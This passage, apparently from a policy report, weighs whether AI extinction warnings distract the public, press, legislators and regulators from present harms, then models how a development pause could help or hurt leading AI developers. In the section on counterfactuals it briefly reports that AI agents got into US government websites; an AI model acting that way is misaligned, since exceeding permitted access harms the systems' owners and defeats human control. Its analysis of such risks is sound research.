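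None of the experiments studied officials specifically, though many people who make the argument care most about officials' attention. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys of officials from 2022 and 2023, but these can show only what officials thought in each year. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would have to give it to some officials and not to others. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), counts Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against simple distraction of individuals but treats funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

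When the paper came out, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, publicly admitted that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes between distraction of individuals and distraction among the advocacy groups that influence policy, and thinks neither has happened.

All the fieldwork took place in 2024, before employees and chief executives of the leading companies called for a slowdown. People may respond differently to a warning from Anthropic's chief executive than to a headline rewritten by ChatGPT.

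### Which warnings people find persuasive

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They are open about being advocates. The Seismic Foundation, which led the work, wants to mobilise the public in favour of rules that reduce AI risk, and the other contributors came from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the danger of extinction seriously but doubt that talking about it is a good way to build a movement.

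A survey of 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high score.

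Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The wording of individual messages also mattered. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

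The test can only rank the themes, and present harms ranked well ahead. It does not show that jobs messages raise concern or that extinction messages lower it, because nobody measured how worried respondents were before and after. A respondent who picked a message about jobs also could not pick one about extinction, so the method assumes the competition for attention that the distraction argument depends on, and cannot be used to prove it. If the public does have limited attention for AI, campaigners who talk about extinction looked badly placed to capture it, at least in October 2025.

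The paper recommends using people's worries about jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Campaigners who follow this advice will talk more about present harms, so it is hard to make the usual accusation that they distract from those harms. A critic might still object that they are using present harms as a means to another end.

One weakness in the plan was that people in the focus groups, though they cared a great deal about their jobs, rarely connected them with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

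### What happened to public opinion

By late September 2026 the public was hearing the warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a mid-September poll for Politico in which 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

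If the distraction argument were right about the public, worry about present harms should have fallen, or at least stopped growing, as fear of extinction spread. The best evidence comes from pollsters who have asked the same question more than once. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers extinction, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers jobs. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes an earlier Quinnipiac poll that also covers jobs.

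| Opinion of US adults | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (liberals) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) | YouGov |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (conservatives) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) | YouGov |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Birnbaum |
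| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Birnbaum; Quinnipiac University Poll |

Worry about jobs rose sharply. Among adults under 30, the share who expect fewer jobs went from 61 to 73 percent in two years. But both series on jobs end before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's essay put extinction on the front pages, so they can't show whether that coverage changed how much people worry about jobs. Only the question about daily life was asked both before and after that month, and the answers showed a two-point fall, well within the margin of error.

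The other polls from September each cover only one point in time, but none suggests that people had stopped caring about jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-month survey that found continuing wide concern that AI will take jobs. Most Americans also worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll taken on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about eight in ten said the same about protecting workers, so at least about six in ten must have wanted both.

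There is less evidence on privacy and misinformation. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that majorities expected AI to put their personal information at risk, but a single survey cannot show whether that concern rose or fell. Birnbaum mentions other surveys, also from before September, in which concern about misinformation was growing.

Not every measure of worry about AI has risen. A pollster writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that the share of voters who say AI makes them feel worried had fallen over three years to around four in ten. Pew found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI grew from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. The two polls asked different questions, and someone may be more concerned than excited without feeling worried from day to day.

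Some evidence suggests that people who worry about one harm from AI also worry about others. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects. Fear of extinction has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to think it very important to limit AI's damage to the environment, and about as likely to want protection for workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). If fear of extinction made people care less about present harms, we would expect liberals to be the ones neglecting them.

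This does not prove that one worry causes the other. A general dislike of AI, or of the people who sell it, could produce both, and Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Rising worry about jobs also doesn't completely rule out distraction, because it might have risen faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Layoffs and new products were affecting opinion at the same time. But the simple prediction that people would worry less about their jobs as they worried more about their survival has failed so far.

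Most of these questions let people express concern about every risk at once. The distraction argument might find more support in questions that make them choose, since politicians respond to the public's priorities as well as its fears. When Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned them more, 52 percent of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The Foundation for American Innovation's pollster found that voters leaned towards economic disruption over loss of human control. In both polls, more people chose the familiar danger, but neither result shows whether the balance has shifted over time.

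People may also fear extinction without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Only 6 percent of them named AI as one of their two most important issues, although 27 percent thought that humanity was likely to go extinct because of it. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

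## Have the warnings changed what the press, legislatures and regulators work on?

If warnings of extinction distract anyone from present harms, they should distract editors, legislators and regulators first. People may be able to worry about both, but front pages have limited space, and a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition.

### The press

The largest count of news coverage is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They started with 1.2 million English-language online articles, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that contained at least one of 41 AI-related terms. They kept those from national news sites with a rating for political bias, and could download 42,853. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out articles that mentioned a harm from AI, summarised each harm and sorted the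 summaries into categories. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

About half of the articles (50.6 percent) raised what Allaham and colleagues call societal risks, such as job losses and political deception. A third raised legal and rights-related risks, mainly discrimination and privacy violations. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent, and environmental risks came last worldwide, at 1.9 percent. In North America, 50.9 percent of articles raised societal risks and 6.7 percent raised existential ones. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of articles on existential risks, at 9 percent.

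About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk. If each had displaced an article on a present harm, coverage of present harms would otherwise have been at most about 8 percent higher. The true figure is probably lower, since an article could raise several kinds of risk. But GPT-4o may have missed some articles, because Allaham and colleagues required it to find only 70 percent of the cases that human readers had marked in each category they kept. Paywalls and dead links also prevented them from collecting most of the articles they wanted, so subscription newspapers, which many officials read, are probably underrepresented. And the count gives a front-page story the same weight as one that nobody noticed.

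A bigger problem for the distraction argument is that the study pools all 34 months, so it cannot show whether coverage of discrimination fell after the March 2023 pause letter.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a similar method to compare 7,893 American articles from 69 outlets by political leaning. When writing about unsafe AI systems, right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets concentrated on weak safeguards and unreliable answers. Yet right-wing outlets also covered discrimination or toxic content more often, in 36.1 percent of their articles compared with 24.9 percent on the left, which is the opposite of what would be expected if extinction crowded out discrimination.

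Right-wing and left-wing outlets often meant different things by AI bias. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about police who arrested a woman eight months pregnant after a facial recognition error. Right-wing outlets also wrote less about jobs, inequality and the environment (25.7 percent of articles, against 36.7 percent on the left). An outlet's politics seems to explain these differences at least as well as limited space for coverage does. The right-wing group also contains only about 460 articles.

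A much smaller Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), compares coverage over time, which the other two do not. The researchers searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI. Of the 318 they found, 74 were really about AI. Three researchers divided these up and classified each by its core argument, counting 31 on short-term risk, 11 on long-term or existential risk and 32 on neither. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, pieces on short-term risk increased most, while those on long-term risk increased more modestly.

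The distraction argument predicts the opposite, but 74 opinion pieces are not much evidence against it. They show what people wanted to write and what editors would print, which may differ from what reporters investigated. One of the coders, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the pieces, and a colleague coded those two. One of them, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", appeared in *Göteborgs-Posten* six days after the newspaper ran a piece accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Warnings may therefore increase attention to present harms partly by provoking people to object to the warnings.

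None of these studies extends to September 2026. The Swedish study suggests that the warnings in 2023 came mostly from academics, who wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. Politicians wrote none.

### Congress and the states

American legislators took up AI quickly in 2023. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) counted nearly three dozen congressional hearings that year by October, and more than 30 bills focused on AI in that Congress. Turner Lee's *How Congress can secure Biden’s AI legacy* reports that state lawmakers introduced over 440 percent more AI bills that year than in 2022.

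Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped statements from 15 hours of testimony by theme, looking for assumptions that senators shared with the industry. Three stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI companies serve the national interest.

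Leach thinks the hearings gave too little attention to present harms such as scams, discrimination and energy use, and attributes this to the focus on AI's promised benefits. Senators repeated companies' hopes of curing cancer and slowing climate change, often without the companies' own qualifications. Warnings of extinction did not persuade them to consider a halt. At the second hearing, where Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both signatories of the pause letter, testified, subcommittee chair Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".

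One of Russell's statements to the senators does support DAIR's complaint that fear and hype go together. He said that artificial general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

None of the 21 witnesses on Leach's list represented a trade union, a civil rights organisation or a consumer group. Eight worked for technology companies, and another five had current or past ties to the industry. The rest were four academics, three media executives and lobbyists, and New Hampshire's secretary of state. Still, two of the six hearings were entirely about present harms, one on journalism and one on election deepfakes. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped to write DAIR's reply to the pause letter, testified at the sixth hearing.

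The study is one researcher's interpretation. Leach chose passages to illustrate themes and did not measure how much time each risk received. Leach also puts the number of participants at sixteen but lists twenty-one. Counting the lines spent on each kind of risk in the public hearing transcripts would be a more direct test of distraction.

State committees paid even less attention to extinction. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) searched all 50 states for official AI committees and found 31, of which 18 had published a report. It recorded every risk each report mentioned and compared the results with 65 documents in the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn mostly from research.

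| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 61% | 70% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Privacy and security | 44% | 68% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% |
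| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

All but one of the 18 reports date from 2023 or later, when the committees almost certainly knew of the warnings. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, while 11 raised discrimination or toxic content. Someone worried about extinction could reasonably complain that present harms had drawn attention away from that risk.

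Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The repository selects documents because they classify risks, whereas a state committee might mainly want to know how AI could speed up its offices. Their count also treats a passing mention the same as a whole chapter, and many of the mentions were brief. The committees gave more space to benefits than to risks in every part of the economy, and mentioned no risks in agriculture. They also heard little from the people most likely to raise present harms. Of the 35 outsiders who contributed to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

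By 2025 Congress was more interested in competition with China than in either kind of danger. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) reports that Congress had earlier been considerably open to licences, which Sam Altman had proposed at the first of the Senate hearings, and to compulsory audits. On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", and its chair, Ted Cruz, wanted to remove restraints on the industry. R Street favours light regulation and welcomed the change.

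The AI bills that made progress were about present harms. The Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, became law in May 2025. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such deepfakes sue for up to $250,000, according to Legisletter's *AI Regulation*, a guide to lobbying Congress. Warnings of extinction had been circulating for almost three years by then and had not stopped either bill.

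### The Bletchley summit and the safety institutes

The warnings had their clearest effect in Britain. In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, the government announced a taskforce on advanced models, which by November had become the AI Safety Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the institute as having around £100 million and dozens of researchers. The United States also announced an institute that November, with $10 million and about a dozen staff.

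Both institutes mainly tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Neither had the power to regulate. According to Araujo and colleagues, some analysts complain that such institutes specialise too narrowly and may neglect fairness and bias.

The international summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 also emphasised extreme risks. Three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction or loss of control, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said beforehand that they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias or job loss, which they thought existing international and national processes could address better. That division of labour is sensible if those processes are working, but it would not reassure a critic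 who thought nobody was dealing with bias at home.

So the warnings probably did set part of the government's agenda. It is harder to say whether present harms got less attention as a result. The institute was a new body with its own money, so it took resources from work on present harms only if the government would otherwise have spent that money, or its ministers' time, on them. The clearest evidence would be the workload of existing regulators, such as the staff hours that privacy and consumer agencies spent on AI before and after the summit.

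President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, signed two days before the summit opened, dealt with both kinds of risk. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and directed federal agencies to act on bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". The order shows that officials could work on both kinds of risk at once, though they might have done more about bias if they had not also been thinking about catastrophe.

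Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he signed a new one that shifted the executive branch's focus from managing risk towards global AI dominance, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence*. The shift was not complete, since later guidance from the White House budget office still emphasised trustworthy AI.

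Both institutes changed their names that year. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would focus on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as making child abuse images with AI. In March the US standards agency, NIST, removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the American institute's research partners. In June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would develop voluntary standards with industry, test for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems.

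The British institute kept the most dramatic dangers and dropped bias, as critics had feared, but it also took on more work against crimes that people already commit with AI, so it replaced one present harm with another. In the United States, safety and fairness both lost priority to growth and national security in 2025. That doesn't fit the distraction argument, in which one loses attention because the other gains it. Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, a column by a former official who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, similarly argues that rivalry between the United States and China has left discrimination, harm to children and existential risk all neglected.

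### Grunewald's five indicators

The five indicators that Swoboda and colleagues borrow from Erich Grunewald date from late 2023. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, but disclosed this and called each indicator weak on its own.

Grunewald looked first at policy, pointing to Biden's order and to bipartisan bills introduced in Congress between June and November 2023 on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and other present harms. But introducing a bill takes a member of Congress little effort, and most bills never get a vote. Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence that the warnings had shifted attention.

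The second indicator was Google searches, which showed more interest in algorithmic bias and AI ethics after the warnings of spring 2023 than before. Grunewald also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other subjects, allowing for general interest in AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies) in searches for existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for Emily Bender. It also went with a fall of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for AI ethics, so the results were mixed. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The estimates are reliable only if nothing else affected both kinds of search at once, which is unlikely because a single new chatbot could do so. Copyright is also a much wider subject than AI, so changes in searches for it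 may be unrelated to AI.

The third indicator was the Twitter follower counts of critics such as Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. These critics gained followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before, and Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan had sudden jumps. Some of the new followers may have come for the argument about extinction, so follower counts may be a poor measure of interest in biased software.

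Fourth, some groups working on present harms received more money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grants are better evidence than follower counts, because money a foundation gives to one cause is no longer available for another. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The comparison also covers only a few recipients and two funders.

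Grunewald's last indicator was an analogy with the environment. Concern about climate change did not obviously stop governments from dealing with air pollution, and the share of deaths from air pollution has fallen over three decades in high- and middle-income countries. Grunewald gave this little weight because the share might have fallen faster if nobody had worried about the climate. People who care about pollution also usually care about climate change, whereas many critics of AI think extinction is a fantasy.

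Together, the indicators make it look very unlikely that interest in present harms suddenly collapsed in 2023, but they are much weaker evidence against a small or slow decline.

### Since September 2026

The autumn of 2026 should be a better test because the warnings were much louder. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* provides a baseline for the states. It reported around June that legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year. But comparing that number with a count from September onwards would be misleading, because most state legislatures finish by early summer and return in January, and members of Congress spent much of October campaigning for the midterms. There would be fewer bills on deepfakes in October than in March even if Jacob Coxon had never resigned from Anthropic. The first fair comparison will be between the sessions that open in January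 2027 and the same weeks of 2025 and 2026.

Until then, the only evidence is individual cases. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act addresses extinction, while New York and New Mexico still had rules in progress on data centres, a present harm. These few cases show that work on present harms has not stopped completely, though it may have slowed. There is no evidence yet on less publicised subjects such as hiring software.

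The White House responded to the autumn's events with a voluntary, "morally binding" agreement, which Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed on 29 September. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone. The agreement is unlikely to have distracted regulators from discrimination or fraud, because it gave them nothing new to do.

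### What would have happened without the warnings?

Even a complete count of bills would not show what legislators would have worked on without the warnings, because other events always happen around the same time. OpenAI released GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter in 2023. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay both came in September 2026. Late that month, according to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A legislator who then set aside a bill on software used in hiring to write one on rogue agents might have been reacting to the break-in rather than to the warnings.

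A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead in both directions. If an incident draws legislators away from present harms, the shift will wrongly appear to be an effect of the warnings. A startling new product can also make people worry more about both their jobs and extinction. This would look like evidence against distraction even if the warnings were drawing some attention away from present harms. Grunewald's search data and the Swedish opinion pieces both have this weakness.

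One solution is to compare warnings that happened to come out on quiet days with those that came out on the day of an unrelated event that took over the news, such as a hurricane or a major court ruling. Researchers could look at what newspapers and legislators did in the following weeks. If warnings distract from present harms, coverage of those harms and the number of bills about them should fall more after the quiet days, when more people heard the warning. Economists have used the Olympic Games in much the same way to study whether news coverage affects American disaster relief. But there have been few prominent warnings about AI, so this would work better for local newspapers, which differ in what they print on any given day, than for Congress.

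An experiment on state legislators would be more convincing. There are more than 7,000 of them, and they introduce enough AI bills to measure. Before a session opens, researchers would assign legislators at random to one of four briefings:

- a warning about extinction;
- a factual account of a recent AI incident, with no warning attached;
- both the warning and the incident;
- an unrelated subject, such as rural broadband.

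People who did not know which briefing each legislator had received would then classify the bills that legislator sponsored over the session. If legislators who received the warning sponsored fewer bills on present harms than those who did not, the warning distracted them, whereas if they sponsored more, the two concerns reinforced each other. Comparing the second and third groups would show what a warning adds when legislators already know about the incident, as they did last September. Unlike the respondents in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, legislators have to choose which bills to write.

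Legislators also talk to each other, so a warning given to one would soon reach colleagues in the other groups and blur the comparison. Researchers could assign whole chambers instead, but with only 99 of them, a small effect would be hard to detect. A briefing is also much weaker than a month of front-page coverage, so if it had no effect, critics could fairly reply that nobody had tested the kind of warning they object to.

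## How could a pause help the leading developers, and how could it hurt them?

A pause could help the leading developers by costing their rivals more than it costs them, by preserving their lead, or by letting them spend less on research. It could also hurt them by giving rivals time to catch up and by delaying the income they need to pay for their computers. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the details of the pause.

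### A cost that does not grow with the company

Suppose a law requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on audits, security and reporting. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 20 percent of it on compliance, while a firm with $68 billion would spend about 0.015 percent. If both would otherwise keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the law would wipe out the start-up's profit and reduce the large firm's by less than a thousandth.

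Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue would cut the start-up's cost to zero and leave the large firm's unchanged. The heaviest burden, 2 percent of revenue, would then fall on companies just above the threshold. With the same profit margin, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would have its profit fall from about $100 million to $90 million, and would need revenue of about $550 million to recover. A company near the threshold might therefore delay growing or sell itself to a larger competitor. A charge that rises gradually with revenue would avoid this sudden increase in cost. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet on sale would be exempt.

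The example exaggerates the difference if audits cost more for a company with many models or data centres, as they probably would.

### Stopping the clock

Now suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower and both advance at the same speed. Nobody cheats, and a company that has to wait makes no progress.

- **A six-month cap at the leader's present level.** The leader stops at once. The follower reaches the cap after four months, waits for the other two, and comes out level.
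- **A six-month freeze on all training.** Both stop, so the leader is still four months ahead at the end.
- **A six-week delay by the leader alone.** The lead shrinks to about two and a half months.
- **A licence.** The leader gets one in two months and the follower in six. The follower loses four months more than the leader, and the gap widens to eight.

*AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, also distinguishes a freeze that holds each company at its current level from a cap that lets laggards catch up with the leader. Either could be called a six-month pause, but a leader that wanted protection would support the freeze and oppose the cap.

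Critics of licensing mostly have something like the last case in mind. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares Sanders's proposal with India's decades of industrial licensing, when large businesses hired lawyers and cultivated friends in government. A leading AI developer might also get its licence sooner for reasons other than political influence, such as having worked with the same safety testers before. But if the regulator took the same time to review both applications, the licence would work like a freeze and the gap would stay at four months.

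Some AI progress would continue during a real pause. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, warns that governments might ban large training runs but leave companies free to improve their algorithms, refine existing models and buy more hardware. For example, a company might continue its research at half the normal speed during a pause and use the results as soon as it ends.

| Hypothetical rule | Gap afterwards if waiting stops all progress | Gap afterwards if research continues at half speed |
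|---|---|---|
| Six-month cap at the leader's level | 0 months | 2 months |
| Six-month freeze on training | 4 months | 4 months |
| Six-week delay by the leader alone | 2.6 months | 3.3 months |
| Licence: two months for the leader, six for the follower | 8 months | 6 months |

Continued research therefore reduces the harm a cap does to the leader and the harm a slow licence does to the follower. Under the cap, the leader saves up three months' worth of progress over the six months, while the follower, which waits for only the last two months, saves up one month's worth.

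Computing power can accumulate during a pause too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which the stock of chips doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of that stock. At that rate, both companies in the example would come out of a six-month freeze working about 1.4 times as fast, and the follower could do four months' work in under three. The leader would be just as far ahead in capability, but the follower would need less time to reach the leader's level. If the leader alone could afford to keep buying chips, its lead would start to grow when the freeze ended.

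### Copying, and rivals abroad

The example also assumes that the follower would advance just as fast without the leader, which is doubtful, because followers learn from the leader's methods and train on its models' answers. In Gan's model, the follower does some research of its own and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by copying. Copying helps less as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in

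T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap in capability, δ the share of it that copying closes each month, and a the speed of the follower's own research. In Gan's main scenario, a six-month lead takes 12 months to close.

A four-month lead might also take 12 months to close, if the follower relied heavily enough on copying. The formula then implies that a six-month cap would remove about four fifths of the gap, and that the last fifth would take another six months to close. So a cap may hurt the leader much less than the simple example suggests.

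The 12 months come from a judgement by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so a year is also roughly the longest the leading American developers could stop completely and stay ahead.

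Leaders would not have to stop completely. In Gan's model, a leader stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which takes only about 0.9 percent of the leader's computing power. If the leader uses 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Gan also finds that when both countries pause, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a one-year pause and 5.7 after a two-year pause, because chips keep piling up. The AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder" that could fuel very fast progress if an international agreement broke down.

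During a pause, the leading developers may lose customers before they lose their technical lead. A foreign company that has closed most of the gap can sell a nearly equal model while its American competitors wait. That would hurt American start-ups as well as the leaders, and the start-ups usually have less money to survive on.

### Later revenue, nervous investors and frightening products

Developers recover a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors match it and profit margins shrink. Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that each week of delay shortens this period. He was discussing government restrictions on releases, and his argument is strongest when one company has to wait and its rivals do not. If every developer waits, the leader's existing model stays at the frontier for longer, so the leader earns more from it but receives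 income from its new model later. The leader could gain or lose money overall.

The effect on developers depends largely on what they may do with their chips during a pause. The AI Futures Project suggests that they could spend all their computing power on serving customers during a short pause. In a longer slowdown, they would have to spend at least 70 percent on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. Either rule would keep money coming in, but a stricter one might not. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a policy in which a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, and later all the computing power that it does not need to repeat its normal development schedule. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of its services over five years, but all of it over the first two. Gan models only one developer, but Google and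 Meta could probably survive two years without AI customers more easily than OpenAI and Anthropic, because they have other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell AI.

A pause could make it harder for the leading developers to raise money. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. The payments are due whether or not Anthropic has a new model to sell. If a pause delayed the income from new models, lenders could charge more interest, shareholders could pay less for new shares, and the company might have to give up some of its computing capacity. The companies with the largest commitments relative to their revenue would suffer most, and those may well be the leaders. But investors who believed that a pause would keep competitors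 out might pay more for the leaders' shares.

The writer Cory Doctorow thinks the AI business depends on such promises. He describes the AI bubble as the latest in a series of swindles by monopolists who need to persuade investors that they can keep growing (Doctorow, 2026). If he is right, a real pause would be dangerous for the companies because it would interrupt the growth they had promised.

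When a developer warns that its product is dangerous, the product sounds powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. A sceptic could see this as excellent advertising. The selected companies got something their competitors could not buy, and everyone else heard how capable it was. But Anthropic also gave up sales to other customers, and a cautious customer may prefer a supplier that does not warn about its own products.

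Warnings about AI's dangers can work as advertising without any law being passed. A company could profit from such a warning but lose money if a government acted on it, so evidence that warnings increase sales does not show that a pause would help the company.

### Would the leaders gain by racing less?

Companies in a race may all spend heavily just to keep their places. A rule that slowed them all could save them money without changing their ranking, much as rival advertisers might all gain from a ban on advertising.

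Economists who model AI races have mostly studied the risk of disaster, not how much companies could save by slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government rule. In their model, each company can race, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the more capable company's AI is ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

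In their model, the slowdown removes the leader's advantage instead of freezing the ranking. The leader may race a little further, but then it pauses while the follower races to catch up. After that, both advance at the speed of safety research, as they would under the cap in the timing example, but they do so voluntarily.

Whether the companies slow down depends on the hazard of racing, the speed of safety research, and how each company's progress affects its own profit and its rival's. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two companies that start level cannot sustain a permanent slowdown, because either would do better by racing. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, constant racing by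 both is not stable. Between these thresholds, both patterns are stable, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle range, with g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1. The hazard is 0.9, which falls between the limits of 0.5 and 1. A company with a small lead that slows down for a while against a rival that never does ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing. A selfish company could therefore race today and still sincerely want a rule that binds its rival. If companies can hide their internal models for long enough, each can build a lead before the other notices, and the slowdown collapses.

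This model has only two companies and no new ones can enter, so it cannot show whether a rule would keep start-ups out. Research in the model also has no direct cost, so the leader cannot save money by stopping.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a third company. All three start level and compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by one destroys the value of all. A company accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least

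Nr + κ(N − 1)π

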